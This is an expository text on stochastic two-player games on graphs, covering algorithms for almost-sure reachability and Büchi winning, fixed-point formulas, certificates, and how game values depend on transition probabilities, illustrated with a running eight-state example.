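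The same idea works for concurrent games, where the counter of a state is the number of moves player 1 has left there. When we delete a state t, we look up all combinations of a state s and moves a and b that can lead to t, and cross out move a at s if it hasn't been crossed out already. When the counter of s reaches zero, we delete s. We look up each combination once for each state in its support, so the running time is linear in the size of the game, which de Alfaro and colleagues define as the sum of the sizes of all the supports.

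## Checking that a target can be reached with probability one

Player 1 meets a safety condition by staying out of the forbidden states, and may do this by waiting somewhere harmless forever. Waiting is not enough for a reachability condition, because player 1 must get the play into a target set. When some moves are random, this may take any number of attempts. We use the game with eight states again, now with g as the target.

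First we make the target absorbing, as de Alfaro and colleagues do. We delete the edges from g to a, d and h and give g a self-loop, which leaves 13 edges. Player 1 wins as soon as the play enters g, so later moves should not count. Without this step, the procedure below would instead compute the states from which player 1 can visit the target infinitely often with probability one, as *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) points out. For example, if the only edge from g led to x, the procedure would delete g and then all the other states, even though player 1 wins from g.

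### Reaching the target surely

If player 1 must reach the target on every possible play, chance counts as a second opponent. The winning set is then player 1's attractor to the target, which we build with Pre as before. Outside the attractor, player 1's states have no edge into it, and every state of player 2 or chance has an edge that stays outside. So whatever player 1 does, some play stays outside forever and never reaches the target. That play defeats player 1 even if it has probability zero.

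In the example, the attractor of {g} is {g}, so player 1 wins surely only from g. From a, player 1 cannot rule out the play a, r, a, r, ... without going to c, where player 2 chooses the next move.

*Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* gives the example of a sender who repeats a message over an unreliable network until it arrives. Like someone tossing a coin until it shows heads, the sender succeeds almost surely but not surely. Sure reachability is therefore the wrong test for any system that relies on retrying, but it suits requirements so critical that they must be met whatever the random outcomes.

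In a turn-based game without chance moves, player 1 can force the play to the target from exactly the states in the attractor. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that every state then has value 0 or 1, because player 2 can keep the play away from the target forever from any state outside the attractor. With chance moves, a state can have a value strictly between 0 and 1, such as q, from which player 1 reaches g with probability 0.5. A state outside the attractor can also let player 1 reach g with probability one, as a does.

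### Why a positive chance is not enough

We could count chance on player 1's side instead and use the positive attractor of {g}, which holds every state except c and x. But this set is too large:

| State | Best probability of reaching g |
|---|---|
| g, r, a | 1 |
| q, d, h | 0.5 |
| c, x | 0 |

Both r and q can lead to g, and q is fifty times as likely to do so. But if r fails, the play returns to a and player 1 can try again, whereas if q fails, the play moves to x and player 1 has no second attempt.

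We cannot repair this by keeping the states from which player 1 can reach g with positive probability and can also avoid c and x forever. This test removes q and d, from which chance may lead the play to x, but it keeps h. From h, player 1 can reach g with positive probability by going to d, and can avoid c and x by staying at h, but no strategy does both. Bertrand and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which player 1 can either stay put or take a single action that leads to the target or to a trap with equal probability.

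So a state belongs to the winning set only if a single strategy keeps the play inside the winning set and gives it a chance of reaching the target. Because this condition refers to the winning set itself, we find the set as we did for safety, by starting with all states and deleting those that fail the condition.

### The procedure

```
make every target state absorbing
U := all states
repeat
    P := positive attractor of player 1 to the target, within U
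    C := the states of U that are not in P
    D := positive attractor of player 2 to C, within U
    delete the states in D from U, and player 1's edges into D
until C is empty
return U
```

If player 1 uses only the edges that are left, player 2 can make sure that a play from any state in C never reaches the target. The set D contains C and all states from which player 2 or chance can force the play into C with positive probability. We delete D from U by running the safety procedure with C as the forbidden set.

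As in the safety procedure, the remaining states form a trap for player 2. Only player 1's states can have edges that leave the trap, so those are the only edges we delete, and the next pass can treat the trap as a complete smaller game.

The two kinds of set change in opposite directions. Within each pass P grows from the target outwards, and from pass to pass U shrinks. Here is the trace for the example:

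| Pass | Hopeless states C | Other states in D | Edges of player 1 deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, x | q, d | a to c, h to d | a, r, g, h |
| 2 | h | none | none | a, r, g |
| 3 | none | none | none | a, r, g |

In pass 1, c is hopeless because player 2 can move from c to x. Chance can move from q to x, so q is in D, and d is in D too because its only edge leads to q. From the four remaining states, player 1 can avoid x forever.

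This pass keeps state h. It is in P because the route through d and q to g still exists when we compute P, and it is not in D because nothing forces player 1 to leave h. By the start of pass 2 we have deleted d, which player 1 cannot enter without risk. The only edge h has left is its self-loop, so g can no longer be reached from h, and we delete h. In pass 3 every remaining state is in P, and the procedure stops.

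The owner of c determines which step, if any, rules it out. If player 1 owned c, player 1 could move to a, so c would be neither hopeless nor in D, and the answer would be a, r, c and g. If chance owned c, the play could reach g from c through a, so c would be in P. But chance could also move from c to x, so c would still be in D, and the answer would again be a, r and g.

Adding a single edge can also cause the deletion of states that would otherwise remain. Suppose chance could move from r to x with any positive probability, however small. Pass 1 would then add r to D, followed by a, because both edges from a lead to deleted states. Only g and h would remain, and pass 2 would delete h, so player 1 could win with probability one only from g.

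### Simpler and shorter versions

If there is no player 2, the first step is an ordinary path search, because a state is in P exactly when some path in the remaining graph leads from it to the target. This is the classical algorithm for Markov decision processes that Chatterjee and colleagues describe. The second step still needs an attractor, which they call the random attractor because only chance can force player 1 into C. In the courier's problem, no path leads from the breakdown state to the target, so pass 1 deletes that state together with the chance state "on the road". The depot stays because the courier can take the ferry, and pass 2 confirms the answer. Without the ferry, pass 1 would delete the depot too.

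The pseudocode for Markov decision processes in Bertrand and colleagues' book has two errors that should be corrected before programming it. It stays in the states outside the positively winning set instead of those inside, and it stops when the set has changed instead of when it has not. Bertrand and colleagues name the correct set when they explain the first pass. Their proof repeats the first error in its formulas, but its argument uses the correct set.

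Doyen (2022), in *Stochastic Games with Synchronizing Objectives*, gives a compact form that goes back to de Alfaro and Henzinger. It combines the two demands on player 1's strategy in one operator. For sets Y and X of states, APre(Y, X) contains

- every state of player 1 with at least one edge to a state that is in both Y and X;
- every state of player 2 whose edges all lead to states in both Y and X;
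- every chance state whose edges all lead into Y and at least one of whose edges leads into X.

In one round, player 1 can then be sure of staying in Y and has a positive chance of entering X. With T as the target set, the winning set is

νY. μX. (T ∪ APre(Y, X)).

μ stands for the least fixed point and ν for the greatest. To evaluate the formula, we start with Y as the set of all states. We grow X from the empty set until it stops changing, take the result as the new Y, and repeat until Y stops changing.

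In the example, the first round removes c and x. In the second, q stays out of X because it has an edge to x, which is no longer in Y. So d has no edge into X, and neither does h, whose edges lead only to d and to itself. This round removes q, d and h. The third removes nothing, which leaves a, r and g. The formula removes q and d one round later than the procedure above, and h in the same round.

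### Reading off a winning strategy

In the last pass, every remaining state has a level in the positive attractor of the target. In the example, g has level 0, r has level 1 and a has level 2. Player 1 moves to a lower level wherever it has a choice, so it always goes from a to r. This strategy is memoryless and deterministic.

The play stays in the final set because neither player 2 nor chance has an edge out of it, and player 1's strategy never uses one. At each state of player 1 the strategy lowers the level, at each state of player 2 every edge lowers it, and at each chance state at least one edge does. So there is some p > 0 such that, from any state in the set and whatever player 2 does, the play descends straight to the target with probability at least p. If a descent fails, the play is still in the final set and another can begin. The probability that every descent fails is therefore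 zero, so the play reaches the target with probability one.

We have to take the levels from the last pass. Suppose a also had an edge to q. In the first pass, r and q both have level 1, so moving to q looks as good as moving to r, although moving to q loses half of the time. By the last pass, q has been removed and only the move to r remains.

Staying in the final set does not guarantee reaching g either. For example, we can add a state w of player 1 whose only edge leads back to a, and an edge from a to w. The procedure keeps w, since player 1 can win from there. But if player 1 moves from a to w every time, the play stays in the final set forever without reaching g. The levels rule out this strategy because w has level 3, so moving from a to w increases the level.

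De Alfaro and colleagues also give a strategy that doesn't use levels. At each state, player 1 chooses uniformly at random among all the edges left after the last pass. In the game with the waiting room, player 1 goes from a to r with probability 1/2. This wastes some rounds in w but still reaches g with probability one, because a random choice among all the remaining edges always has a positive probability of lowering the level. A strategy that left out some of these edges might fail, though it would still work in a safety game.

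### Why player 1 cannot win from a deleted state

We still need to show that the procedure deletes no state from which player 1 could have won. We fix one strategy for player 2. At a state in C, player 2 takes an edge that stays in C. At any other state in D, player 2 takes an edge to a lower level of the attractor to C. In the example, player 2's only decision is at c, and player 2 goes to x.

Pass 1 deletes the states in D, which include C. Neither player 1 nor chance has an edge from C into P, since a state with such an edge would be in P. At each of its states in C, player 2 has an edge that stays in C and takes it, so a play that enters C never reaches the target. From the rest of D, the play enters C with positive probability whatever player 1 does, and player 1 then loses.

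In the later passes, player 1 can still use edges that the procedure has deleted, but these all lead to states deleted in an earlier pass. A play in the set C of pass 2 therefore either stays in C for ever and never reaches the target, or is taken by player 1 to a state deleted in pass 1, where player 1 fails with positive probability. The same reasoning covers the rest of D, and then pass 3, pass 4 and so on.

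From state h, player 1 never reaches g if it stays at h for ever, and reaches g with probability 0.5 if it goes to d. Delaying the move or randomising its timing doesn't help, because if the probability that player 1 ever leaves h is λ, it reaches g with probability λ/2, which is at most 0.5.

Doyen gives a lower bound on the probability of failure. Let n be the number of states and η the smallest positive transition probability. From every deleted state, player 2's strategy keeps the play away from the target forever with probability at least ηⁿ, whatever strategy player 1 uses. The bound is very loose. In the example it is 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶, while the true probability is at least 0.5 from every deleted state. The bound matters because it is positive and does not depend on player 1's strategy.

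De Alfaro and Henzinger proved this duality, in which player 2 has a single spoiling strategy wherever player 1 cannot win almost surely. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, trace the duality to a general theorem about stochastic games and show that it can fail when players pursue several conditions at once. For a single target, the procedure also constructs both players' strategies, which the general theorem does not.

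### Why limit-sure winning adds nothing here

In a turn-based game, player 1 cannot win even limit-surely from a deleted state, that is, by choosing strategies that succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. De Alfaro and colleagues derive this from the fact that player 2's spoiling strategy is memoryless.

Fixing this strategy for player 2 leaves a finite Markov decision process in which only player 1 makes choices. In such a process, player 1 always has a memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal for reaching a target. If player 2 always goes from c to x, player 1 has two choices at a and two at h, which gives four memoryless deterministic strategies. Player 2's strategy prevents all of them from reaching g with probability one from any deleted state. Since no other strategy does better than the best of these four, the value of every deleted state is below one.

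The argument would fail if player 2 had to remember the past. Fixing a strategy with unlimited memory leaves a decision process with infinitely many states, in which a best strategy need not exist. Player 1 might then be able to bring the probability of reaching the target arbitrarily close to one without attaining it. This can happen when both players move at the same time.

Doyen's bound leads to the same conclusion and also gives a gap below 1. In a turn-based game with n states and smallest probability η, the value of a state is either exactly 1 or at most 1 − ηⁿ. This gap can be too small for double-precision arithmetic to detect. Suppose 18 chance states stand in a row. Each leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to the next state with probability 0.1, except that the last leads to a trap instead. From the first state, the play ends in the trap with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Double-precision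 arithmetic rounds the value, 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, to exactly 1, so a program that checks whether the computed value equals 1 would wrongly report a win. The graph procedure works back from the trap and deletes all 18 states in its first pass.

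## Checking that a target can be visited infinitely often with probability one

A Büchi condition, unlike a reachability condition, requires the play to visit the target infinitely often, so a target state counts only if player 1 can continue from it without leaving the winning set.

The fixed-point formula for a Büchi condition with target set B differs from the reachability formula in one term. It replaces the target set T with B ∩ Pre(Y), the states in B from which player 1 can make sure that the next state lies in Y. Since Y shrinks from round to round, a state in B may belong to this set in one round and not in the next.

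### Winning surely

If player 1 must win on every possible play, chance again counts as a second opponent. The winning set is

νY. μX. ((B ∩ Pre(Y)) ∪ Pre(X)).

The formula defines the largest set Y such that from each state in Y, player 1 can force the play, whatever chance does, to a target state from which player 1 can force the next state into Y again. We evaluate it in the same way as the reachability formula. Every state has an edge, so Pre(∅) is empty and X first becomes B ∩ Pre(Y). X then grows into player 1's attractor to these target states, which becomes the new Y.

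On the game with eight states, this takes two rounds. In the first round g counts, but no other state is added, because only r and q have edges to g and chance can send the play elsewhere from both. So Y becomes {g}. In the second round g no longer counts, because its edges lead to a, d and h, which were all removed from Y in the first round. Y becomes empty, so player 1 cannot win surely from any state. From a, for example, chance might send the play from r back to a every time.

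If r always led to g, the answer would be a, r and g, and player 1 could visit g every three rounds.

### Winning almost surely

For almost-sure winning, we replace Pre(X) with the operator APre(Y, X) from the reachability formula:

νY. μX. ((B ∩ Pre(Y)) ∪ APre(Y, X)).

This is the largest set Y such that from each of its states player 1 can keep the play in Y forever while always having a positive chance of reaching a target state from which it can stay in Y. De Alfaro and Henzinger proved that the formula is correct, even for concurrent games. They apply APre only to states outside B, but this makes no difference because X never grows beyond Y, so player 1 can stay in Y from any target state where it can make progress towards X.

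The following table traces the formula on the original game and on a changed game in which g leads only to d.

| Round | Y at the start | Original game: does g count? | Removed | Changed game: does g count? | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight states | yes | c, x | yes | c, x |
| 2 | a, r, g, h, d, q | yes, through a, d or h | q, d, h | yes, through d | q, d, h |
| 3 | a, r, g | yes, through a | none | no | a, r, g |

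In both games, rounds 1 and 2 remove the same states as for reachability. In round 3 of the original game, player 1 can still go from g to a, so a, r and g remain. In the changed game, the only edge from g leads to d, which was already removed. No target state counts any more, so X stays empty and all three remaining states are removed.

Player 1 can still reach g with probability one from a, r and g in the changed game, because reachability doesn't depend on what happens after the first visit to g. But every visit to g now leads through d to q, and from there to x with probability 1/2. The play visits g at least k times with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, and twice on average. It visits g infinitely often with probability zero, so the one edge to a determines whether the value is 1 or 0.

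The deletion procedure, run without making the target absorbing, gives the same answer in two passes. In pass 1 of the changed game, c and x are hopeless. Player 2's positive attractor to them adds q, d, g, r and a, in that order. The target g joins because its only edge leads to d, and r then joins because chance may move from r to g. Only h is left. Player 1 can stay there for ever but can no longer reach g, so pass 2 deletes it. The edge from r to g, which was player 1's only way to reach the target in the reachability problem, is the reason r is deleted here.

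Being able to avoid the trap after a visit is not enough either. Suppose g leads to d or h. Player 1 can then go from g to h and stay there forever without risking x, but it cannot return to g without risking x at q. The Büchi set is again empty.

A similar loss occurs in a nine-state example from *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022). There are six states from which player 1 can reach one of the two targets without first entering a forbidden state, but only four from which player 1 can visit the targets infinitely often. The other two are a target with no outgoing edges and a state from which player 2 can move to that target. If we gave the dead end a self-loop, as we do when preparing the graph, player 1 would win from all six states.

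### Playing the winning strategy

Player 1 needs no memory. At a state that is not a target, it moves to a lower level of X, using the levels from the last round, as it does for reachability. At a target, it may take any edge that stays in the winning set. In the original game, it goes from a to r and from g back to a.

As with reachability, the play stays in the winning set and almost surely visits a target. It is then still in the winning set, so it almost surely visits a target again, and so on. Each of these countably many visits happens with probability one, so with probability one they all happen.

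This works because the game is finite. With infinitely many states, the chance of descending to a target could shrink towards zero along the play. *Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* (2012) rules this out by assuming that there is a finite set of states that the play visits infinitely often with probability one. It proves that, if player 2 also has finitely many choices at each state, the fixed-point characterisation still holds and player 1 still has a memoryless winning strategy.

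Player 1 also has some freedom in how it wins, though less than in a safety game. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) describes many winning strategies at once by specifying edges that player 1 must never use and groups of edges that it must use under a certain condition. If the play visits the starting states of such a group infinitely often, player 1 must use an edge from the group infinitely often.

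Suppose we add the waiting room w again, which player 1 can enter from a and which leads only back to a. Player 1 must never go from a to c or from g to d or h, and must not stop trying the edge from a to r. It can wait n times before its n-th attempt at r and still win almost surely. But suppose that on its k-th visit to a it chooses r with probability 1/2ᵏ and w otherwise. The expected number of attempts at r over the whole play is then 1, so player 1 almost surely stops trying r and visits g only finitely often.

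### Two simpler views of the condition

If there is no player 2, we can test a memoryless strategy without fixed points. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) recalls that player 1 wins almost surely if and only if it has a strategy under which a target remains reachable from every state that the play can reach. The strategy that goes from a to r and from g to a passes this test, since the play can visit only a, r and g, and each has a path to g. It fails in the changed game, where the play can get from g to x, which has no path back to g.

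*Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020) also describes how to turn the Büchi condition into a reachability condition. At each visit to a target, we toss a fair coin. Heads ends the game in a new final state, and tails lets the play continue. If the play visits targets infinitely often, the coin almost surely lands heads at some point. If there is a positive probability of only finitely many visits, there is also a positive probability that every toss lands tails. So player 1 can almost surely reach the final state exactly when it can almost surely visit the targets infinitely often.

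Adding the coin preserves whether the Büchi condition can be won with probability one, but not its value. In the changed game, let f be the probability of reaching the final state, starting with an arrival at g. Then f = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · f, so f = 2/3, while the value of the Büchi condition is 0. If the coin shows heads with probability ε, then f = 2ε/(1 + ε). This is about 0.02 for ε = 0.01 and tends to 0 as ε does.

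Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, use small probabilities of this kind to compute values for all parity conditions, of which Büchi conditions are a special case. They add a winning and a losing final state and choose the probabilities of ending in them so that every optimal strategy for the new reachability game is also optimal for the original parity game. They do not expect the method to be fast in practice, because the probabilities have to be extremely small.

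### Removing the chance states

There is a translation in the opposite direction, which removes chance altogether. Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger (2003), in *Simple stochastic parity games*, translated turn-based games with chance into games without chance, so that player 1 wins the new game surely from exactly those states from which it wins the old game almost surely. For a Büchi condition, we replace every chance state s that is not a target with three states:

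- s now belongs to player 2, who chooses between s₀ and s₁.
- s₀ belongs to player 2 and is a target. Its edges are the old edges of s.
- s₁ belongs to player 1 and is not a target. It has the same edges as s₀.

At a chance state that is not a target, player 2 either lets player 1 pick the successor, or picks it and gives player 1 one visit to a target. A chance state that is a target becomes a state of player 2 and remains a target.

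Phalakarn and colleagues give the construction for parity conditions, which assign each state a number called its priority. Their version allows any number of priorities and has an extra layer of states between s and the states where a player picks the successor. A Büchi condition has only two priorities, 0 for targets and 1 for all other states, so each state in the extra layer has a single edge. We can therefore leave the layer out and get the three states above. With more priorities the game grows further, by a factor linear in their number, according to *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Qualitative Probabilistic Parity Games*.

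We can check the construction against the two formulas. In the new game we use the formula for sure winning, so s enters X when both s₀ and s₁ are in X:

- s₀ is a target of player 2, so it is in X exactly when all its edges lead into Y.
- s₁ belongs to player 1, so it is in X exactly when at least one of its edges leads into X.

Together, these are the conditions that APre(Y, X) imposes on a chance state. If s is a target, the new game requires only that all edges of s lead into Y, as B ∩ Pre(Y) does in the old game. In every round, the sure formula for the new game therefore gives the same Y on the old states as the almost-sure formula for the old game, so the translation is correct in both directions.

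#### Why one target visit is the right price

If the play visits a chance state infinitely often, it almost surely takes each of that state's edges infinitely often. This property, called fairness, helps player 1 because the play will eventually take an edge that leads towards the target, but it will also eventually take an edge that leads into a trap.

The rules of the translated game reproduce both effects. If player 2 picks the successor infinitely often, player 1 collects infinitely many target visits and wins. To avoid this, player 2 must let player 1 pick every time from some point on. Player 1 then gets the helpful edge, as it eventually would from chance. But player 2 can still use a harmful edge once, which is enough if the edge leads to a trap. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (2014) interprets player 2's picks as giving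 player 1 target visits only in order to reach a cycle on which player 1 loses, which corresponds to reaching that cycle with positive probability in the original game.

At r, player 2 can let player 1 pick, and player 1 then goes to g. If player 2 picks a itself, the play visits the target at r₀ and soon returns to r, because player 1 goes from a to r again. Player 2 can keep picking a so that the play never reaches g, but the play then visits r₀ infinitely often and player 1 wins. In the old game, the endless play a, r, a, r, ... has probability zero, but it prevented player 1 from winning surely.

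At q, player 2 picks x, which allows a single visit to q₀. The play then stays in x, which has only one edge, so we can assign it to player 2 without adding any states. Player 1 gets no further visits and loses. The probabilities 1/100 and 1/2 do not affect the result in either case, which depends on whether player 2 has to allow visits again and again or just once.

The translated game has 12 states and 23 edges, compared with 8 and 15 before. In general, each chance state with k edges becomes three states with 2k + 2 edges, so the size of the game grows only by a constant factor. Any program for Büchi games without chance can then solve the original problem. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) uses the translation to extend its faster algorithm to games with chance.

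The idea is slightly older than the 2003 paper. In *Trading Probability for Fairness* (2002), Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger used the same choice between s₀ and s₁ as one part of their translation of concurrent games, where simultaneous moves require additional steps. They warn that the new game is only a means of computing the answer and no longer models the original system in any natural sense. *Controlling a random population* (2019) calls a version for Markov decision processes folklore. In that version, player 2 may interrupt, and each interruption counts as a visit to the target.

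Banerjee and colleagues instead keep the graph as it is and give the chance states to a fair opponent, who must take every edge of a state infinitely often if the play visits that state infinitely often. A fair opponent has more freedom than chance, because it could make a coin alternate strictly between heads and tails, whereas real tosses almost surely produce two heads in a row infinitely often. For conditions on the states that the play visits, such as Büchi conditions, player 1 nevertheless wins from the same states in both cases. A condition about two heads in a row requires the state to record the last toss, and fairness then forces heads to follow heads infinitely often.

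### A certificate for the winning states

Suppose someone claims that player 1 can win almost surely from all states in a set W. We could run the whole procedure again, but it's easier to check a certificate. Jurdziński and colleagues call such certificates witnesses and define them for concurrent games. In a turn-based game, the certificate consists of one chosen edge for each of player 1's states in W and a whole number, the rank, for each state in W. It is valid if it passes two checks:

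1. **No forced exit.** From every state in W, player 1's chosen edge, every edge of player 2 and every edge of chance lead into W.
2. **Progress.** At every state in W that is not a target, player 1's chosen edge, every edge of player 2 and at least one edge of chance lead to a lower rank.

Target states need to pass only the first check, because the play may start a new descent from any rank after a visit. A state with the lowest rank in W cannot pass the second check, so it must be a target.

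For the original game, W = {a, r, g} with ranks 2, 1 and 0, and player 1 chooses the edges from a to r and from g to a. Both edges of r stay in W, and the one to g lowers the rank. The edge from a to r also lowers the rank, and the edge from g to a, the last of the four to check, stays in W.

The argument for the winning strategy, with ranks in place of levels, shows that a valid certificate proves the claim. This argument does not depend on how the ranks were found, so an error in the program that produced them cannot make us accept a false claim. Checking a certificate takes linear time because we look at each state and edge at most once. The levels from the last round of the formula can always be used as ranks.

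False claims fail these checks. In the changed game, {a, r, g} fails the first check because the only edge from g leads to d. In the original game, adding h to W fails because the first check rules out the edge from h to d and the second rules out the self-loop, leaving no edge to choose at h. Adding d and q as well also fails, because chance can move from q to x.

To prove that player 1 can win surely, we require every edge of chance, instead of at least one, to lower the rank.

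### A certificate for the states left out

The certificate for W does not show that W contains every state from which player 1 can win with probability one, because the empty set passes both checks in every game. A complete answer therefore also needs a certificate that player 2 can make player 1 fail with positive probability from every state outside W.

This certificate consists of a chosen edge for each of player 2's states outside W and a rank, starting from 0, for every state outside W. States in W count as having infinite rank. The conditions depend on the state:

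| Owner | At a target | At any other state |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 | every edge lowers the rank | no edge raises the rank |
| player 2 | the chosen edge lowers the rank | the chosen edge does not raise the rank |
| chance | at least one edge lowers the rank | at least one edge lowers the rank, or no edge raises it |

Suppose the play starts from a state of rank k and player 2 uses its chosen edges. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability. Whenever the play reaches a chance state with an edge to a lower rank, it takes such an edge with probability at least p. If it does so every time, the rank never rises and can fall at most k times, so this happens with probability at least pᵏ, whatever player 1 does. In that case the rank falls after every visit to a target, so the play visits targets at most k times and player 1 loses.

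The value of the state is therefore at most 1 − pᵏ, so player 1 cannot win limit-surely from it either.

In the original game, the states outside W are c, x, q, d and h. The following ranks are valid:

| State | Rank | Why the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | its only edge leads back to x |
| c | 0 | player 2 moves to x, which has the same rank |
| q | 1 | chance can move to x |
| d | 2 | its only edge leads to q |
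| h | 3 | its edges lead to h and d, so neither raises the rank |

The deletion procedure produces such ranks as it runs. In each pass, we give all hopeless states the next free number and then count upwards through the levels of player 2's attractor. In the changed game, this gives c and x rank 0, q rank 1, d rank 2, g rank 3, r rank 4, a rank 5 and h rank 6. The target g passes because its only edge leads to d, which has a lower rank.

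A certificate that leaves out too many states cannot be valid. Suppose someone claims that player 1 cannot win from any state of the original game. Then every edge from the target g must lower the rank, so g must rank higher than a. Player 1 must not be able to raise the rank at a, so a must rank at least as high as r. The edge from r to g therefore raises the rank, which is allowed at the chance state r only if another edge from r lowers it. The only other edge leads to a, which ranks at least as high as r, so no choice of ranks works.

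Jurdziński and colleagues proved that every state belongs either to a valid certificate for player 1 or to a valid certificate for player 2, even in concurrent games. Anyone who has computed the winning set correctly can therefore always supply both certificates, and others can check them without knowing how the set was computed.

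## Why the transition probabilities are not needed

The procedures for reachability and Büchi conditions use only the edges of the game graph, not the probabilities on them. The proof that this is correct in a finite game uses only the fact that, for some fixed p > 0, every possible transition has probability at least p. The size of p affects how long player 1 has to wait and how often player 2 succeeds in spoiling, but not the winning set.

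### The winning half of the proof

Let W be the set of states that the Büchi procedure returns for a turn-based game, k the number of states in W, and p the smallest positive transition probability. Player 1's winning strategy keeps the play in W. For reachability, we first make the target absorbing.

From any state in W, the play visits a target within the next k rounds with probability at least pᵏ, whatever player 2 does. After the first round the play is still in W, at level k − 1 or lower. From there, the level falls in each round with probability at least p, and if it falls every time, the play reaches a target within k − 1 more rounds.

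Now cut the play into blocks of k rounds. The bound holds after every possible history, so player 2 gains nothing by remembering what happened in earlier blocks. Each block misses the target with probability at most 1 − pᵏ, given everything that came before, so the probability of missing it in N blocks in a row is at most

(1 − pᵏ)ᴺ,

which tends to zero as N grows. We can start counting at any round M, so for each M the probability of no visit after round M is zero. There are only countably many choices of M, so with probability one there is no last visit.

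In the game with eight states, W = {a, r, g}, so k = 3, p = 0.01 and pᵏ is one in a million. The bound guarantees a 99 per cent probability of visiting g only after about 4.6 million blocks. Play from a reaches that probability after 459 attempts at r, or 918 rounds, because only one of the three states in W is a chance state.

De Alfaro and colleagues use the same block argument for concurrent games. In these games, player 1 chooses uniformly at random among the moves that keep the play in the winning set. If player 1 never has more than m moves, p/m replaces p.

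### The losing half, and two games with one graph

Player 2's certificate shows that a state of rank j outside W has a value of at most 1 − pʲ, which is the bound we need.

If two finite turn-based games have the same graph but different probabilities, W and both certificates computed for the first game are also valid for the second. This is because every check on a certificate concerns only edges and ranks. In both games, player 1's strategy wins almost surely from every state in W, and player 2's strategy prevents an almost-sure win from every other state. Only the bounds can change, because the second game may have a different p.

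*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) likewise gives operators that compute the almost-sure and limit-sure winning sets of concurrent games from the supports alone. Chatterjee credits de Alfaro and Henzinger with the result that, for every parity condition, two concurrent games with the same supports have the same states of value 1.

### How long player 1 has to wait

Each block succeeds with probability at least pᵏ, so player 1 needs at most 1/pᵏ blocks on average, and the expected wait for the next visit is at most k/pᵏ rounds. The expected wait is therefore finite wherever player 1 wins almost surely. De Alfaro and colleagues proved the same result for reachability in concurrent games, but it does not extend to states where player 1 wins only limit-surely.

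The average number of rounds needed to reach g depends heavily on the transition probabilities. From a, each attempt at r takes two rounds and succeeds with probability 0.01, so the play reaches g after 200 rounds on average. If we lower 0.01 to 0.000001, the average rises to 2,000,000 rounds, but the winning set is still {a, r, g}.

The expected wait can be long even when no transition probability is small. Suppose the target is twenty heads in a row with a fair coin, and every tail sets the count back to zero. The game has 21 states and every transition has probability at least one half, but reaching the target takes 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 tosses on average, or about 24 days at one toss per second. With k = 21 and p = 1/2, the bound k/pᵏ gives 44 million tosses, 21 times the true average.

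The average number of rounds also depends on the strategy. If we add the waiting room w and player 1 chooses uniformly between r and w, player 1 needs 400 rounds on average instead of 200.

### Which values depend on the numbers

The graph also determines which states have value 0 for reachability, namely those outside the positive attractor of the target. The transition probabilities can therefore affect only the values strictly between 0 and 1. The table shows the example with its original probabilities and with two changes.

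| | Original | r leads to g with 0.000001 | q leads to g with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a, r, g | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of q, d, h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of c, x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rounds from a to g | 200 | 2,000,000 | 200 |

With the better odds at q, player 1 reaches g from h with probability 9/10, but h is in the winning set only if the edge from q to x is removed.

Chatterjee and colleagues defend requiring a win with probability one, though a designer may find this too strict because a system that works with probability 0.999999 is often good enough. They argue that even where a lower probability would do, the right one is hard to choose because the model simplifies the real system. They also note that analysts of randomised distributed algorithms commonly require correctness with probability one.

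### How far values move when the supports stay the same

If a state leads by chance to the target with probability α, to a trap with probability β, and otherwise back to itself, its value is α/(α + β). When α is 0.000002 and β is 0.000001, the value is 2/3. Swapping the two numbers changes the value to 1/3, although each probability changes by only a millionth. The value depends on the ratio of α to β, so when both are tiny, even a tiny absolute error can change the value a great deal.

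Chatterjee's bound therefore uses ratios. Suppose two games have the same supports and n states, and each positive probability in one game is at most 1 + ρ times the corresponding probability in the other. Then the value of any state, for any parity condition, differs between the games by at most

(1 + ρ)²ⁿ − 1.

The proof starts with Markov chains. By a theorem of Freidlin and Wentzell, the probability that a chain leaves a set of states at a particular exit is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, both with degree at most n and no negative coefficients. The quotient α/(α + β) is the simplest case. If every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, each polynomial changes by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)ⁿ, because no terms can cancel. The quotient therefore changes by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)²ⁿ. A value is never more than 1, so the difference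 is at most the bound above.

Chatterjee extends the bound from chains to games by fixing the players' strategies. An optimal strategy may not exist for a parity condition in a concurrent game, so the proof uses discounted games, in which later rounds count for less and both players have optimal memoryless strategies. The value of the parity game is a limit of the discounted values, and the bound does not depend on the discounting, so it also holds in the limit.

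If q leads to g with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.49, so ρ is about 0.02. With 8 states the bound is 0.38, while the value of h changes by only 0.01. Chatterjee also states the bound with ε/η in place of ρ, where ε is the largest absolute change and η the smallest positive probability in the first game. To be correct, η must be the smallest positive probability in either game. For example, if a probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then ρ is 0.25, but ε/η computed from the first game alone is only 0.2.

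The bound has to include the number of states. In Chatterjee's example, a walker moves along a line with absorbing states at both ends. Suppose the positions run from 0 to 200 and the walker starts at 100. With a fair coin, the walker ends at 0 with probability 0.5. If each step goes towards 0 with probability 0.501, this rises to about 0.6, and with 0.51 it rises to 0.98, because the small bias at each step adds up along the line. The probability stays below 1 because the walker can always reach the other end.

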